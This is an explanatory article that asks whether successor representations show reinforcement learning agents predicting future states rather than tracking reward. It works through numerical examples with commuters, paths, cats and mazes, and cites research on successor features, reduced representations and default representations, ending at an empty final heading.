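# Do successor representations show that reinforcement learning agents predict future states rather than track reward?

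## What would it mean for an agent to predict states rather than track reward?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns to make a series of choices that earn as much reward as possible. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot or, in psychology, a rat or a person. Reward is a number that the agent receives after a choice, and it can stand for points, food or money. Such an agent can learn a successor representation (SR), which is a table of predictions about which situations it will be in later. The table contains no rewards, so an agent that has one might be described as predicting states rather than tracking reward. Whether that description is right depends on what those words mean, and most of them are technical terms.

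### States, policies and values

Suppose a commuter leaves her office every evening and wants a drink before she goes home. Turning left takes her over a footbridge to her usual bar, and turning right takes her through a park to a café. A drink is worth 10 to her at the bar and 6 at the café, and nothing else on either route is worth anything to her.

The office door, the footbridge, the park, the bar and the café are states. A state is the agent's situation as the learning algorithm describes it, and the description can be fine or coarse. "On the footbridge" is one state, or two if the algorithm distinguishes rain from dry weather. Turning left and turning right are actions. The theory usually assumes that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the earlier history would add nothing. Real agents often see too little for this assumption to hold. *Reinforcement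 Learning*, an overview of the field (Murphy, 2025), gives the example of an agent looking at a door when many places in its world have identical-looking doors and the right action differs from one to the next.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and it may be partly random. Under one common policy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one, which is how our commuter discovers the café.

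Later reward counts for less than reward now. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward once more by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 waits at the end of a route. The reward counts as 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight reason to prefer the shorter route. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when the task has no end. γ can also be read as the chance that the task continues for another step. A γ of 0.95 is then like a one-in-twenty chance of stopping at each step, which gives the agent a horizon of roughly twenty steps.

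The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it under a given policy, with later reward discounted. The footbridge gives the commuter no reward, but its value is high because the bar comes next. If γ is 0.9 and the reward on the next step counts in full, the footbridge has a value of 10. Actions also have values, which are the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy. The left turn at the office door has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the right turn has a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. An agent with the correct action values for the best policy can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

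Nobody hands the agent these values, so it has to learn them. What makes this feasible is a relation called the Bellman equation: on average, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the relation as a target. After every step the agent moves its old prediction towards what it has just observed plus the next state's discounted prediction:

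V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has reached, r the reward it received on arriving, and η (eta) a learning rate between 0 and 1. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error. The same rule works for the values of actions. Once the footbridge has a value of its own, the commuter can learn about the left turn when she steps onto the footbridge, before she gets her drink. However, information about reward spreads backwards along the route only one step at a time.

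### When the bar closes

Suppose the bar shuts for good. The commuter finds out on a Saturday, when a friend drives her to the locked door, so she learns of it without setting out from the office or crossing the footbridge. Which way does she turn on Monday evening?

A model-free agent chooses by stored values and doesn't store predictions of which states will follow. If the commuter is model-free, she turns left, because her stored values at the office door are 9 for the left turn and 5.4 for the way to the café. She has no record of where the 9 came from, so what happened on Saturday has not changed it. It will fall only when she walks the route. With a learning rate of one half, Monday's locked door halves the value of the footbridge, from 10 to 5, but leaves the left turn at 9, because she made that turn before she found the door locked. The left turn falls to 6.75 on Tuesday and to 4.5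 on Wednesday. That is below 5.4, so on Thursday she goes to the café.

A model-based agent chooses by computing values at decision time from two records. One is a one-step transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The other lists the reward for each state. What happens on Saturday changes one entry in the reward record. On Monday the model-based commuter stands at the office door, works out step by step where each turn leads, finds no reward at the end of the left-hand route, and goes right. She would manage equally well if the bar stayed open and the council closed the footbridge, because that would change one entry in the transition model and she would use the new entry in the same calculation.

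Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that this is a difference in kind. With a higher learning rate, the model-free commuter would start going to the café sooner, but still not on the first Monday. They also connect model-free learning like hers with an old observation in psychology that people and animals keep habits after the reason for them is gone.

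Flexibility requires extra computation at the moment of choice, whereas the model-free commuter only compares two numbers. Two routes of two steps each are easy to compare, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. Methods such as value iteration are better than trying them all. Value iteration improves a whole table of values in repeated sweeps, and *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation per sweep as proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For four actions and a thousand states, that is about four million operations, and one sweep is seldom enough.

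### A third thing to store

The SR lies between the two. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For each state, the SR stores how often the agent expects to visit every other state later, with visits further in the future counted less. This discounted count is called the state's discounted occupancy. The agent separately learns reward weights, which record how much reward each state gives. It computes a value by multiplying each state's discounted occupancy by the matching weight and adding the results.

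A commuter with an SR stores a prediction that the left turn leads to the footbridge and then to the bar and, separately, a value of 10 for the bar. She doesn't store a value of 9 for the left turn itself. On Saturday the bar's stored value drops to 0. On Monday she multiplies the prediction, which is still correct, by the new value and gets 0 for the left turn. She goes right on her first attempt, without tracing either route in her head.

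Suppose instead that the bar stays open but a fence blocks the far end of the footbridge, so walkers have to take the ring road. The commuter finds the fence on a Saturday walk that starts on the footbridge, and she learns that the footbridge no longer leads to the bar. But her prediction for turning left at the office is a separate entry, learned over many past evenings, and it still puts her at the bar two steps later. On Monday she turns left. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the SR keeps only the long-run totals of the individual steps, so the agent has no detailed map from which to correct the distant entries. It has to walk the route again from the office.

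Dayan was working on a different problem, which was when an agent should apply what it learns about one state to another. He argued that this depends on how similar the states' successors are. The commuter's office might have a front door and a side door that open onto the same pavement. The doors look nothing alike, but they lead to the same places, so what the agent learns about one should apply to the other. Two bus stops on opposite sides of a road look much the same but lead to opposite ends of town. Dayan showed how TD learning methods could produce a representation that reflects this similarity between successors, and he illustrated it with a navigation task.

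Later writers have been more interested in how an SR agent adapts when rewards change, as when the bar closes. Carvalho and colleagues value the SR because an agent using it needs about as little computation to find values as a model-free agent and, when only the rewards change, adapts about as readily as a model-based one. It does need more storage, since a table for a thousand states has a million entries. Neuroscientists were also interested because many of them think the brain chemical dopamine carries the prediction error of TD learning, and using TD learning only to learn values produces behaviour as inflexible as the commuter's. Russek and colleagues wanted to see how much flexible behaviour the same learning rule could support if it had state predictions to work on. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) still treats the SR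 as a candidate for how animal brains represent states, above all in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Experimenters can look for agents that use an SR because they should adapt at once to a closed bar but not to a fenced bridge.

### Four questions inside one

An SR agent still uses reward to choose between actions, so the "rather than" in "predict states rather than track reward" may mislead. Without her reward weights, the commuter could say where each turn leads, but she would have no grounds for preferring either. "Track reward" is also slightly inaccurate, because a model-free value is a prediction of future reward, not a tally of past reward. Since both kinds of agent predict and both use reward, the contrast between them must be more specific. It could lie in at least four places, and an answer about one does not settle the others.

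Whether an agent predicts states or tracks reward depends on what quantity it stores. TD learning estimates a discounted sum of whatever signal a designer gives it. Murphy mentions signals such as whether a loud bang has just occurred or whether a tree is in view. The result is value if the signal is reward, and one column of an SR if the signal is a visit to a state. Researchers can identify the stored quantity by reading a program's code if it is open, but for a rat or a person they have to infer it from choices and brain activity.

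A table of predicted visits can contain no reward values and still depend on reward, because the visits are predicted under a policy. Our commuter's policy took her to the bar on most evenings because the bar was rewarding. If the café had been more rewarding, her forecast for an evening that starts at the office would include the café. It is much easier to establish that the table lists states than that it would be the same whatever the rewards had been.

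Whether the SR is accurate and complete enough to be called a model depends partly on what "model" means, and the literature uses the word in more than one way. Russek and colleagues call the SR "a sort of long-run transition model" and hesitate to call an agent that learns it model-free. Carvalho and colleagues reserve the term "predictive model" for something an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future. They class the SR as a "predictive representation", which holds ready-made answers to only certain questions. The difference is partly terminology, but it also concerns what the agent could work out from its table. Accuracy is a separate issue, because after the fence goes up, the commuter's table has an entry for every place she knows, but some of the entries are wrong.

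An agent built with an SR predicts future states because its designer put those predictions there, so its success does not show that other agents do the same. Most designers do not build in an SR. Murphy's summary of popular methods has eight rows, with a column for what each method learns. The entries are values, policies, a measure of how much better one action is than the average, and, in the single model-based row, a one-step transition model. The SR does not appear. Some agents trained on reward alone might still come to learn something like an SR, but the evidence would have to come from looking inside those agents.

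## How are state predictions kept apart from reward, and where does reward still get in?

A value is a sum of discounted rewards, and that sum can be split into a part about states and a part about reward. Suppose an agent starts in state A, moves to B, goes back to A and finishes in C. If R(A), R(B) and R(C) are the rewards in those states, the agent's discounted total is

R(A) + γR(B) + γ²R(A) + γ³R(C).

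The order of the terms makes no difference to the total, so they can just as well stand together by state:

(1 + γ²)R(A) + γR(B) + γ³R(C).

With γ at 0.9, the multipliers are 1.81, 0.9 and 0.729. They depend only on when the agent visits each state. The SR stores the multipliers, and the reward weights store each state's reward.

The general definition allows for chance, both in the environment and in the policy. The entry in row s and column j of the SR is

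M(s, j) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = j)], starting from s₀ = s.

Here sₜ is the agent's state after t steps, and 1(sₜ = j) equals 1 if that state is j and 0 if it is not. E stands for the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The regrouping then takes three steps:

V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)]
= E[Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ 1(sₜ = j) R(j)]
= Σⱼ E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = j)] R(j)
= Σⱼ M(s, j) R(j).

The second line writes the reward at time t as a sum over all states, in which every term but one is zero. The third line swaps the two sums and moves R(j) outside the average, because R(j) is a fixed number. The last line substitutes the definition of M. The argument assumes that reward depends only on the state. If reward also depended on the action, the table would need a column for each state-action pair.

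These formulas count the starting state as a visit at full weight. Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, as we did in the commuter example, where the drink one step ahead counted in full. Switching to the formulas' convention multiplies the values of both turns by γ, so the left turn's value falls from 9 to 8.1 but the commuter's choice doesn't change.

There is also a formula for the whole table. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

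M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where P holds the probability of each next state under the policy, and I is the table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. P² holds the probabilities for two steps ahead, P³ for three, and so on. (One can also solve the formula for P, which bears on whether the SR counts as a model.) The only ingredients are γ, the transitions of the environment and the policy.

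### Learning the two parts

An agent seldom knows P, so it has to learn M from experience. TD learning does this with almost the same rule that it uses for values:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The states s and s′ are defined as before, and α is the learning rate for the SR. After each step, the agent applies the rule to every column j, so with a table for a thousand states it computes a thousand prediction errors per step, whereas value learning requires only one.

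The error for a value is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is now the reward in s. The error for the SR has 1(s = j) in place of r, and its other terms contain only γ and entries of M. An agent with a broken reward sensor would therefore learn the same table, as long as it kept moving the same way.

Suppose an agent repeatedly follows a path of three states, A1→B1→C1, and its table M starts with zeros everywhere. We set α to 1, which is safe when transitions are deterministic. On the first pass, the agent learns only that being in a state counts as one visit to it, so M(A1, A1), M(B1, B1) and M(C1, C1) become 1. On the second pass, the step from A1 to B1 sets M(A1, B1) to γ × M(B1, B1) = 0.9, and the step from B1 to C1 sets M(B1, C1) to 0.9. M(A1, C1) is still 0 because the agent updated the row for A1 before it learned that B1 leads to C1. The third pass sets M(A1, C1) to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and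 the table is then correct. State predictions spread backwards one step per pass, as values do.

The reward weights have a simpler rule:

R(s) ← R(s) + η[r − R(s)]

The rule for learning the reward in a state s has no discount factor γ and no next state, because the agent is only averaging the rewards it receives in s. Psychologists know it as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from a theory of conditioning published in 1972. Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess (2019) use it to learn rewards in their simulations in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences*.

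### Swapping the rewards on two paths

The example also has a second path, A2→B2→C2, which never meets the first. The reward is 10 at C1, 1 at C2 and 0 at the other states. With γ = 0.9, the part of the SR for the first path is as follows.

| From | A1 | B1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second path has the same numbers, and every entry linking the two paths is 0. The value of A1 is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The value of A2 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An agent that can choose where to start will choose A1.

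Then somebody swaps the rewards and puts the agent at C1, where it finds 1 instead of 10, and at C2, where it finds 10 instead of 1. The SR agent updates its two reward weights and, without changing any entry of M, computes 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 for A1 and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for A2, so it starts from A2. Like the model-free commuter, a model-free agent keeps its stored value of 8.1 for A1 until it walks the path again.

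The SR agent can swap its values for A1 and A2 without travelling from either state again, but it may need to visit the ends several times first. Geerts and colleagues simulated a similar task, with $10 at the end of one chain of states and $1 at the end of another, and set the learning rate for rewards to 0.1. At that rate, the weight for C1 drops from 10 to 9.1 on the first visit after the rewards are swapped, and the agent needs seven visits to each end before A2's value exceeds A1's.

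If the table is independent of reward, it should work equally well for predicting quantities that are not rewards. Sherstan, Machado and Pilarski (2018), in *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation*, tested this in a small grid world. They made up fifty signals for an agent to predict, including waves, random numbers and one that resembled an ordinary reward, and introduced a new one every 50 episodes. For each signal, they compared a predictor that learned the discounted total directly with one that learned only the signal's immediate size in each state and combined this with an SR shared across signals. With γ at 0.9, the SR-based predictions had the smaller error for at least 45 of the 50 signals, whatever the learning rate. They did worse at the start, while the table was still inaccurate. Some of the signals for which the direct predictor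 did better were very small, so Sherstan and colleagues suspect that the SR method is more sensitive to noise.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn the two parts separately and reuse the table. But the agent in the grid world followed a route written by hand, with a random action on 30 per cent of steps, so none of the fifty signals could influence its movements. The agent on the two paths had no decisions to make after the start. Most agents, by contrast, choose their actions to gain reward.

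### How reward gets in through the policy

The commuter's forecast depended on her policy, and a fork on the first path shows how large the effect can be. Suppose B1 has two branches, one to C1, which gives a reward of 10, and one to D1, a dead end with no reward. An agent that has learned this always takes the branch to C1, so its row for A1 has 0.81 for C1 and 0 for D1. If the reward had been at D1, the agent would have learned to go there, and the two entries would be swapped. An agent that tosses a coin at the fork has 0.405 for each. The learning rule is the same in all three cases, but in the first two, reward has determined which next states the agent feeds into it.

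Carvalho and colleagues show the same effect in a larger maze, where the reward is 1 at the goal and −0.1 at every other square. For one square on the shortest route to the goal, the discounted occupancy from the start is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one. A square close to the start has an occupancy of 5.97 under the random policy, because a wandering agent keeps returning to where it began. Under the optimal policy, squares off the shortest route have an occupancy of 0. Someone who saw only the occupancies for the optimal policy could make a good guess at where the goal is.

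The table M does not show how large the reward at the goal is. If the reward were 100 instead of 1, the shortest route would still be the best one, and M would not change. So M can reflect which way the rewards have drawn the agent, but any two sets of rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same M. M therefore depends on reward much more loosely than a stored value does, since a stored value doubles when the rewards double.

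The formula V(s) = Σ M(s, j)R(j) gives the value of continuing with the policy under which the agent learned M. If the rewards change, the best policy may change too, and the agent is then combining new rewards with predictions about its old behaviour. Carvalho and colleagues say the resulting values are inexact but usually better than the old ones, "a good first guess". Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, are more critical. They argue that because the SR depends on the policy, information about goals "inseparably infects the map", and that the SR helps with replanning only if the new policy is similar to the old one.

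The severity of the problem depends on how many decisions lie between the agent and the reward. On the two separate paths there are none, and the first guess is exactly right. At the fork, the agent that always goes to C1 has a 0 for D1 in M, so a reward of any size that later appears at D1 adds nothing to the value of A1. The agent can correct this by policy iteration. It computes values from M, improves its policy where the values allow, learns M for the improved policy, and repeats until nothing changes. But each round requires learning M again, which is the kind of work that storing M was meant to avoid.

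### When reward decides what the agent predicts

An agent that sees the world through a camera cannot keep a table with a row and a column for every state. The usual alternative is successor features. The agent describes each state by a short list of features, φ(s), and predicts the discounted sum of each feature over the future. Carvalho and colleagues use the example of a robot in a kitchen, with features for whether an apple, milk, a fork or a knife is present. The robot predicts apple and milk for the policy "open the fridge", and fork and knife for "open the drawer". The reward weights, w, now apply to features instead of states, so a robot whose task is to fetch milk has a large weight on milk. Multiplying each predicted feature by its weight and adding the results gives the policy's value, as with the SR, provided that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of its features. If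 there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others, successor features are the same as the SR.

In most work, people have designed the features by hand. A program can also learn them without reward, for instance by finding features from which it can reconstruct what the agent saw, but a weighted sum of those features may not equal the reward. To address this, designers commonly train the features and the weights together to minimize the squared error (r − φ(s)·w)². The agent still predicts features of future states, but reward now influences which features it learns. If a robot has only earned reward for milk, nothing in this training leads it to represent knives, and without a feature for knives, no choice of weights will let it evaluate a task that requires one.

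Carvalho and colleagues describe a method that goes further by learning n features for n training tasks and training each feature to predict the reward in one task. The discounted sum of a feature is then the discounted sum of a reward, which is the definition of value. The agent's successor features are therefore n value functions, all for the same policy. They are more useful than a single value function because the agent can combine them to evaluate a new mixture of the old tasks. But calling them predictions of states as opposed to reward would be a stretch.

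A designer can also shrink an SR by keeping all the states and dropping columns. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, model a person who takes ten steps from the office to a beer, such as waiting for the lift and catching a train. A full SR for ten states has 100 entries. Their reduced SR has ten, one for the discounted occupancy of the final, rewarded state from each state. With γ at 0.97, the entry for the first state is 0.97⁹, or about 0.76, and the entry for the last is 1. If the person always goes straight to the beer and no other state is rewarded, multiplying each entry by the beer's reward gives the exact value of that state.

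Shimomura and colleagues set that reward to 1, so the reduced SR and the list of stored values contain the same ten numbers. They differ only once the beer loses its appeal, when an agent with the reduced SR has to change one weight instead of ten values. On the two paths above, an agent that kept only the columns for C1 and C2 could still adjust to the swap.

An agent that keeps only some columns of its successor representation would have trouble accounting for a reward in a place whose column is missing. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, give the example of someone who represents their workplace only by how often they expect to get from there to the bar. This representation leaves out the car, the underground and home, so the person can't readily take account of a reward that appears at the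 station. Musial and colleagues add that there is no definite answer to how an agent selects the columns to keep, though in Shimomura's model the selection depends on reward.

Shimomura and colleagues also simulated what may happen if such a reduced table can no longer change. Suppose the person tries to resist and at each of the nine steps before the beer stays put with a probability of 0.75. The table still contains the predictions for going straight there. Each time they stay put, the value fails to rise as expected, which produces a small negative prediction error and lowers the weight for the beer. Each step forward produces no error. When they reach the beer, it is worth more than the lowered weight, so they get a large positive error, and this keeps happening every time they give in. Shimomura and colleagues suggest that this could reinforce the habit much as a drug would. They also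 tried adding a punishment of −2 straight after the beer. An agent with a separate stored value for each state would eventually value the moment of drinking at 1 − 0.97 × 2 = −0.94. The reduced table has no column for what comes after the beer, and in the simulations the punishment had little effect. These results are theoretical and rest on the assumption that a long-standing habit can leave a person with a rigid, reduced table.

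### Tables for a fixed policy

Reward gets into M when the policy follows reward, so one way to keep it out is to compute M for a policy that ignores reward. A random-policy SR does this by assuming that the agent chooses its actions at random. The agent can still make sensible choices in practice. Reward can't change M, because it can't change the random policy. Musial and colleagues think that people's choices in their experiment probably came from something like a random-policy SR, possibly in reduced form.

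The disadvantage is that the values are wrong for any agent that will choose well later on. Say the fork at B1 still leads to a reward of 10 at C1 and nothing at D1, but C2 now has a reward of 6. The random-policy SR has 0.405 for each branch of the fork, so the value of A1 is 0.405 × 10 = 4.05, while the value of A2 is 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. The agent therefore starts from A2, although starting from A1 and turning towards C1 would have been worth 8.1. The value of A1 is too low because it is calculated as if the agent would turn the wrong way half the time. Piray and Daw say that problems of this kind are easy to construct for any fixed policy, including one that gets this fork right.

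Their own proposal keeps a fixed policy, called the default policy, but lets the agent depart from it with a penalty. In each state the agent chooses a probability for each possible next state, and the penalty, called the control cost, grows as these probabilities move away from those of the default policy. The control cost is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, so it is zero when the agent follows the default exactly. A larger λ increases the penalty for the same departure.

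The cost makes the mathematics much easier. What normally makes planning hard is that the best choice now depends on the best choice at the next fork, which depends on the best choice at the one after that. With the control cost added, picking the best option at each fork turns into taking a kind of average that leans towards the best option, and one equation gives all the values together:

exp(v/λ) = Z P exp(r/λ)

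Here r lists the rewards at terminal states, where an episode ends, and v lists the best achievable values of all the other states, after control costs. P now holds only the default policy's probabilities of stepping from each of the other states into each terminal state. Z, the default representation, resembles an SR for the default policy, but Piray and Daw can use it to compute optimised values. To plan for different goals, the agent changes r and repeats the multiplication with the same Z.

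If the default policy at the fork is a coin toss, and we ignore the penalty for each step, the value of B1 is λ times the natural logarithm of ½exp(10/λ) + ½. When λ is 1, this is 9.31, close to the 10 that an agent could get by always going to C1. When λ is 10, it is 6.20, still more than the 6 on the other path. When λ is 20, it is 5.62, and the agent prefers the other path. As λ grows, the value approaches 5, the plain average that a random-policy SR would give. The agent's choices are biased too. When λ is 10, it goes to C1 only 73 per cent of the time and takes the dead end otherwise.

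A tiny λ would make the planner almost perfect, but Piray and Daw explain that the method multiplies very small numbers by very large ones, so it runs into limits of precision in a brain or a computer. With λ at 0.01, the reward of 10 becomes exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. The method can still work well with reasonable settings. Piray and Daw tested it on a tree of choices seven levels deep, with two branches at each point and random penalties between 0 and 10, and the average total penalty of its paths was close to the minimum. In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, one stored table was enough to find the shortest path between any two squares.

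Another limitation is that the method assumes the agent controls which state comes next. In its basic form, each action leads with certainty to the state the agent picked. Piray and Daw extend it to environments with random outcomes by solving the problem as if the agent had full control, then choosing the actions that come closest to that solution. They show that this fails when, for example, a state leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability whatever the agent does. The method assumes the agent can choose the +10, so it overvalues that state and the agent makes the wrong choice on the step before.

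For the question of whether state predictions are free of reward, the default representation is an odd sort of remedy. Tse and colleagues write its entries as

Z(s, j) is the sum, over all paths from s to j, of the path's probability under the default policy times exp(total reward along the path / λ).

When the default representation is used for planning, its table includes the rewards at non-terminal states but not those at terminal states. In most of their simulations, Piray and Daw give every non-terminal state a reward of −1. Each step then multiplies a path's weight by the same factor, exp(−1/λ), or about 0.905 when λ is 10, which amounts to discounting. Tse and colleagues prove that the SR and the default representation have the same eigenvectors, the basic patterns into which a table can be decomposed, if the reward is constant and negative and both tables are for the same policy.

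If the rewards along the way differ, the tables differ as well. Tse and colleagues built grid worlds where most squares cost 1 and a few red ones cost 20. With λ at 10, an ordinary square would multiply the weight of a path by 0.905 and a red one by 0.135. The leading pattern in the SR reflected only how many steps apart the squares were, whereas the leading pattern in the default representation also showed where the red squares lay. The learning rule that they derive makes the difference plain:

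Z(s, j) ← Z(s, j) + α[exp(r/λ)(1(s = j) + Z(s′, j)) − Z(s, j)]

Unlike the SR's rule, this one has the reward r inside the brackets. As Tse and colleagues point out, an agent can therefore reuse the table unchanged only if the new rewards are at terminal states. If a red square becomes harmless, Z is out of date, but Piray and Daw have a formula that corrects Z for a change in a single state without recomputing all of it.

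In *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026) later combined this way of weighting paths with a smaller table. Their terminal representation is the product Z P from the equation above, so it has a column for each terminal state and none for the others. In a maze with a thousand squares and five exits, it would have about five thousand entries instead of a million. It resembles the reduced SR but includes terminal states that have never given reward, so the agent can compute values at once for any new rewards at the exits. The penalties along the way to the exits are built into the entries, as they are in Z.

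A fixed default policy keeps the goals out of Z. Piray and Daw also consider a default that slowly drifts towards whatever the agent usually does, which gives reward another way to affect Z. They trained such a default for 1,000 episodes in a four-room environment, with the goal always at the same spot in one room. When they moved the goal to another spot in that room, the agent did better with the trained default than with one that moved at random. When they moved the goal to a different room, the agent kept going into the old room first and did worse.

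## Is a successor representation a model of the environment?

The SR depends on three things: the discount factor, the policy and the transitions of the environment. If someone who had only the finished table M could work back to the transitions, there would be a good case for calling M a model. With an exact and complete table, this is possible. Since M = (I − γP)⁻¹, the inverse of M is I − γP, and rearranging gives

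P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

### Working back from M to P

Suppose a cat moves between a kitchen and a garden. If it is in the kitchen, at each step it stays there with probability 0.8 and goes out with probability 0.2. If it is in the garden, it comes in with probability 0.4 and stays out with probability 0.6. With γ set to 0.5, the SR is as follows.

| From | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1.75 | 0.25 |
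| Garden | 0.5 | 1.5 |

To invert a two-by-two table, we swap the two entries on the diagonal, change the sign of the other two and divide everything by the determinant, which here is 1.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5. The kitchen row of M⁻¹ is 0.6 and −0.1, and the garden row is −0.2 and 0.7. Subtracting M⁻¹ from I leaves 0.4 and 0.1 in the kitchen row and 0.2 and 0.3 in the garden row. Dividing by γ = 0.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.4 and 0.6 for the garden, which are the probabilities we started with. We could also have worked out γ from the table, because each row of M adds up to 1/(1 − γ) when the task has no end.

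Carvalho and colleagues describe the SR as a "compilation of the transition matrix" that discards information about individual transitions. Compiled software is a good comparison because it runs fast and is hard to edit, but a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code. "Discards" is too strong for an exact table, which still contains the information in a form that the agent can't use directly.

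An SR agent normally has no reason to recover the transition matrix P, because it can choose actions without it. Inverting the SR table for a thousand states by the usual method takes roughly a billion operations, compared with about four million for one sweep of value iteration. After recovering P, the agent would still have to plan.

### Actions the policy averages away

P contains the transition probabilities under the policy. Each entry is an average over actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one, so very different environments can have the same P.

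Suppose two houses each have a cat flap between the kitchen and the garden. In the first, the flap opens at every push, but the cat usually prefers to lie down and pushes it on only one step in five. In the second, the cat pushes the flap at every step, but the flap is stiff and opens one time in five. Coming back in works the same way in both houses. The probability of going from the kitchen to the garden is 0.2 per step in each house, so the two cats have identical SRs. If a bird lands in the garden, the first cat can be outside in one step, whereas the second will need five steps on average. This difference cannot be worked out from M, however accurate M is.

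The remedy is a separate table for each action. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a table Mₐ that predicts visits for an agent that takes action a once and then follows its policy. If Pₐ holds the transition probabilities for that action, then

Mₐ = I + γPₐM, and therefore Pₐ = (Mₐ − I)M⁻¹/γ.

In the house with the loose flap, the kitchen row is 1.25 and 0.75 for pushing the flap, and 1.875 and 0.125 for lying down. Weighting these rows by 0.2 and 0.8 gives back the 1.75 and 0.25 in M. For the pushing row, the formula for Pₐ gives probabilities of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the garden. In the house with the stiff flap, where pushing is the only action, it gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the two houses now look different.

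An agent with an exact successor table for every action has all the information in a one-step transition model, so it could evaluate policies it has never followed. With a thousand states and four actions, the tables would need four million entries in total. The agent would also have to try every action in every state, as must any agent that learns a one-step model from experience.

### When and how likely

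A single entry of M also combines how soon a visit will happen with how likely it is. When γ is 0.9, an entry of 0.81 can mean a visit that is certain to happen in two steps (0.9² = 0.81) or a 90 per cent chance of a visit on the next step (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

The rest of the table usually shows whether a visit is certain but two steps away, or likely but not certain on the next step. If it is certain but two steps away, the same row has a 0.9 for the state in between. If there is a 90 per cent chance of going straight there, the agent goes somewhere else the other 10 per cent of the time, which adds 0.09 to another column. The ambiguity is therefore a problem for an agent that keeps only a few columns. For example, the reduced SR for the walk from the office to the beer doesn't distinguish a long, certain route from a short, risky one.

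*Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) argues that an agent doesn't need to know exactly when it will reach a state in order to make decisions. This is true if γ is fixed. With γ at 0.9, a certain visit in two steps and a 90% chance of a visit in one step both count for 0.81, so a reward of 10 is worth 8.1 in either case. But if γ dropped to 0.5, the certain visit would count for 0.25 and the likely one for 0.45. An agent that had stored only the 0.81 couldn't make this correction. It also couldn't tell whether it would reach the state before a deadline, such as a bar's closing time.

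### Tables with errors in them

So far we have assumed that M is exact. When an agent learns M from experience, its estimate is partly wrong much of the time, and inverting it can then give meaningless results.

On the path A1→B1→C1, the agent's table after two passes contained 0.9 for visits from A1 to B1 and from B1 to C1, but still 0 for visits from A1 to C1. The formula for P turns these entries into a probability of 1 for stepping from A1 to B1, which is correct, and a probability of −0.9 for stepping directly from A1 to C1. The negative number appears because no environment matches the table. If A1 leads to B1 and B1 leads to C1, then A1 must also lead to C1. The commuter's table is inconsistent in the same way after the fence goes up, because it has a new row for the footbridge and an old one for the office.

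Small errors in the table can also cause large errors in the transition probabilities calculated from it when γ is close to 1. If a cat changes rooms at every step and γ is 0.99, its discounted occupancy of the room it starts in is 50.25. If the agent's estimate of that occupancy is 1 per cent too high and the rest of the table is exact, the formula gives a 34 per cent chance that the cat stays in that room, when the true chance is zero.

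Lehnert and Littman prove a more encouraging result about when such a recovery works. In their set-up, the agent describes each state by a short list of features and has one table per action for turning the present features into successor features. The predictions are for a policy that chooses at random. Their measure of error is the largest mismatch between a prediction and its TD target, which is the present features plus the discounted prediction for the next state. They show that

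one-step error ≤ mismatch × (1 + γm)/γ + a further term,

where the one-step error is the largest error in predicting the next state's features, and m measures the size of the largest one-step table. Their training procedure favoured an m of about 1. If γ is 0.9, the mismatch is then multiplied by 2.1, so a mismatch of 0.01 allows a one-step error of at most 0.021. The further term is zero if the tables for the different actions fit together in the way that M and Mₐ do above. If they don't, it can become large. With the same settings and feature lists of length 1, it is about forty times the misfit.

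The example of the cat that changes rooms is consistent with this result. The 1 per cent error in its table is an error of 0.5 in a single entry, which creates a mismatch of about 0.5, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The guarantee depends on how well the predictions agree with one another from step to step, and an error that is small relative to a large entry can still disrupt that agreement.

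### What compression leaves out

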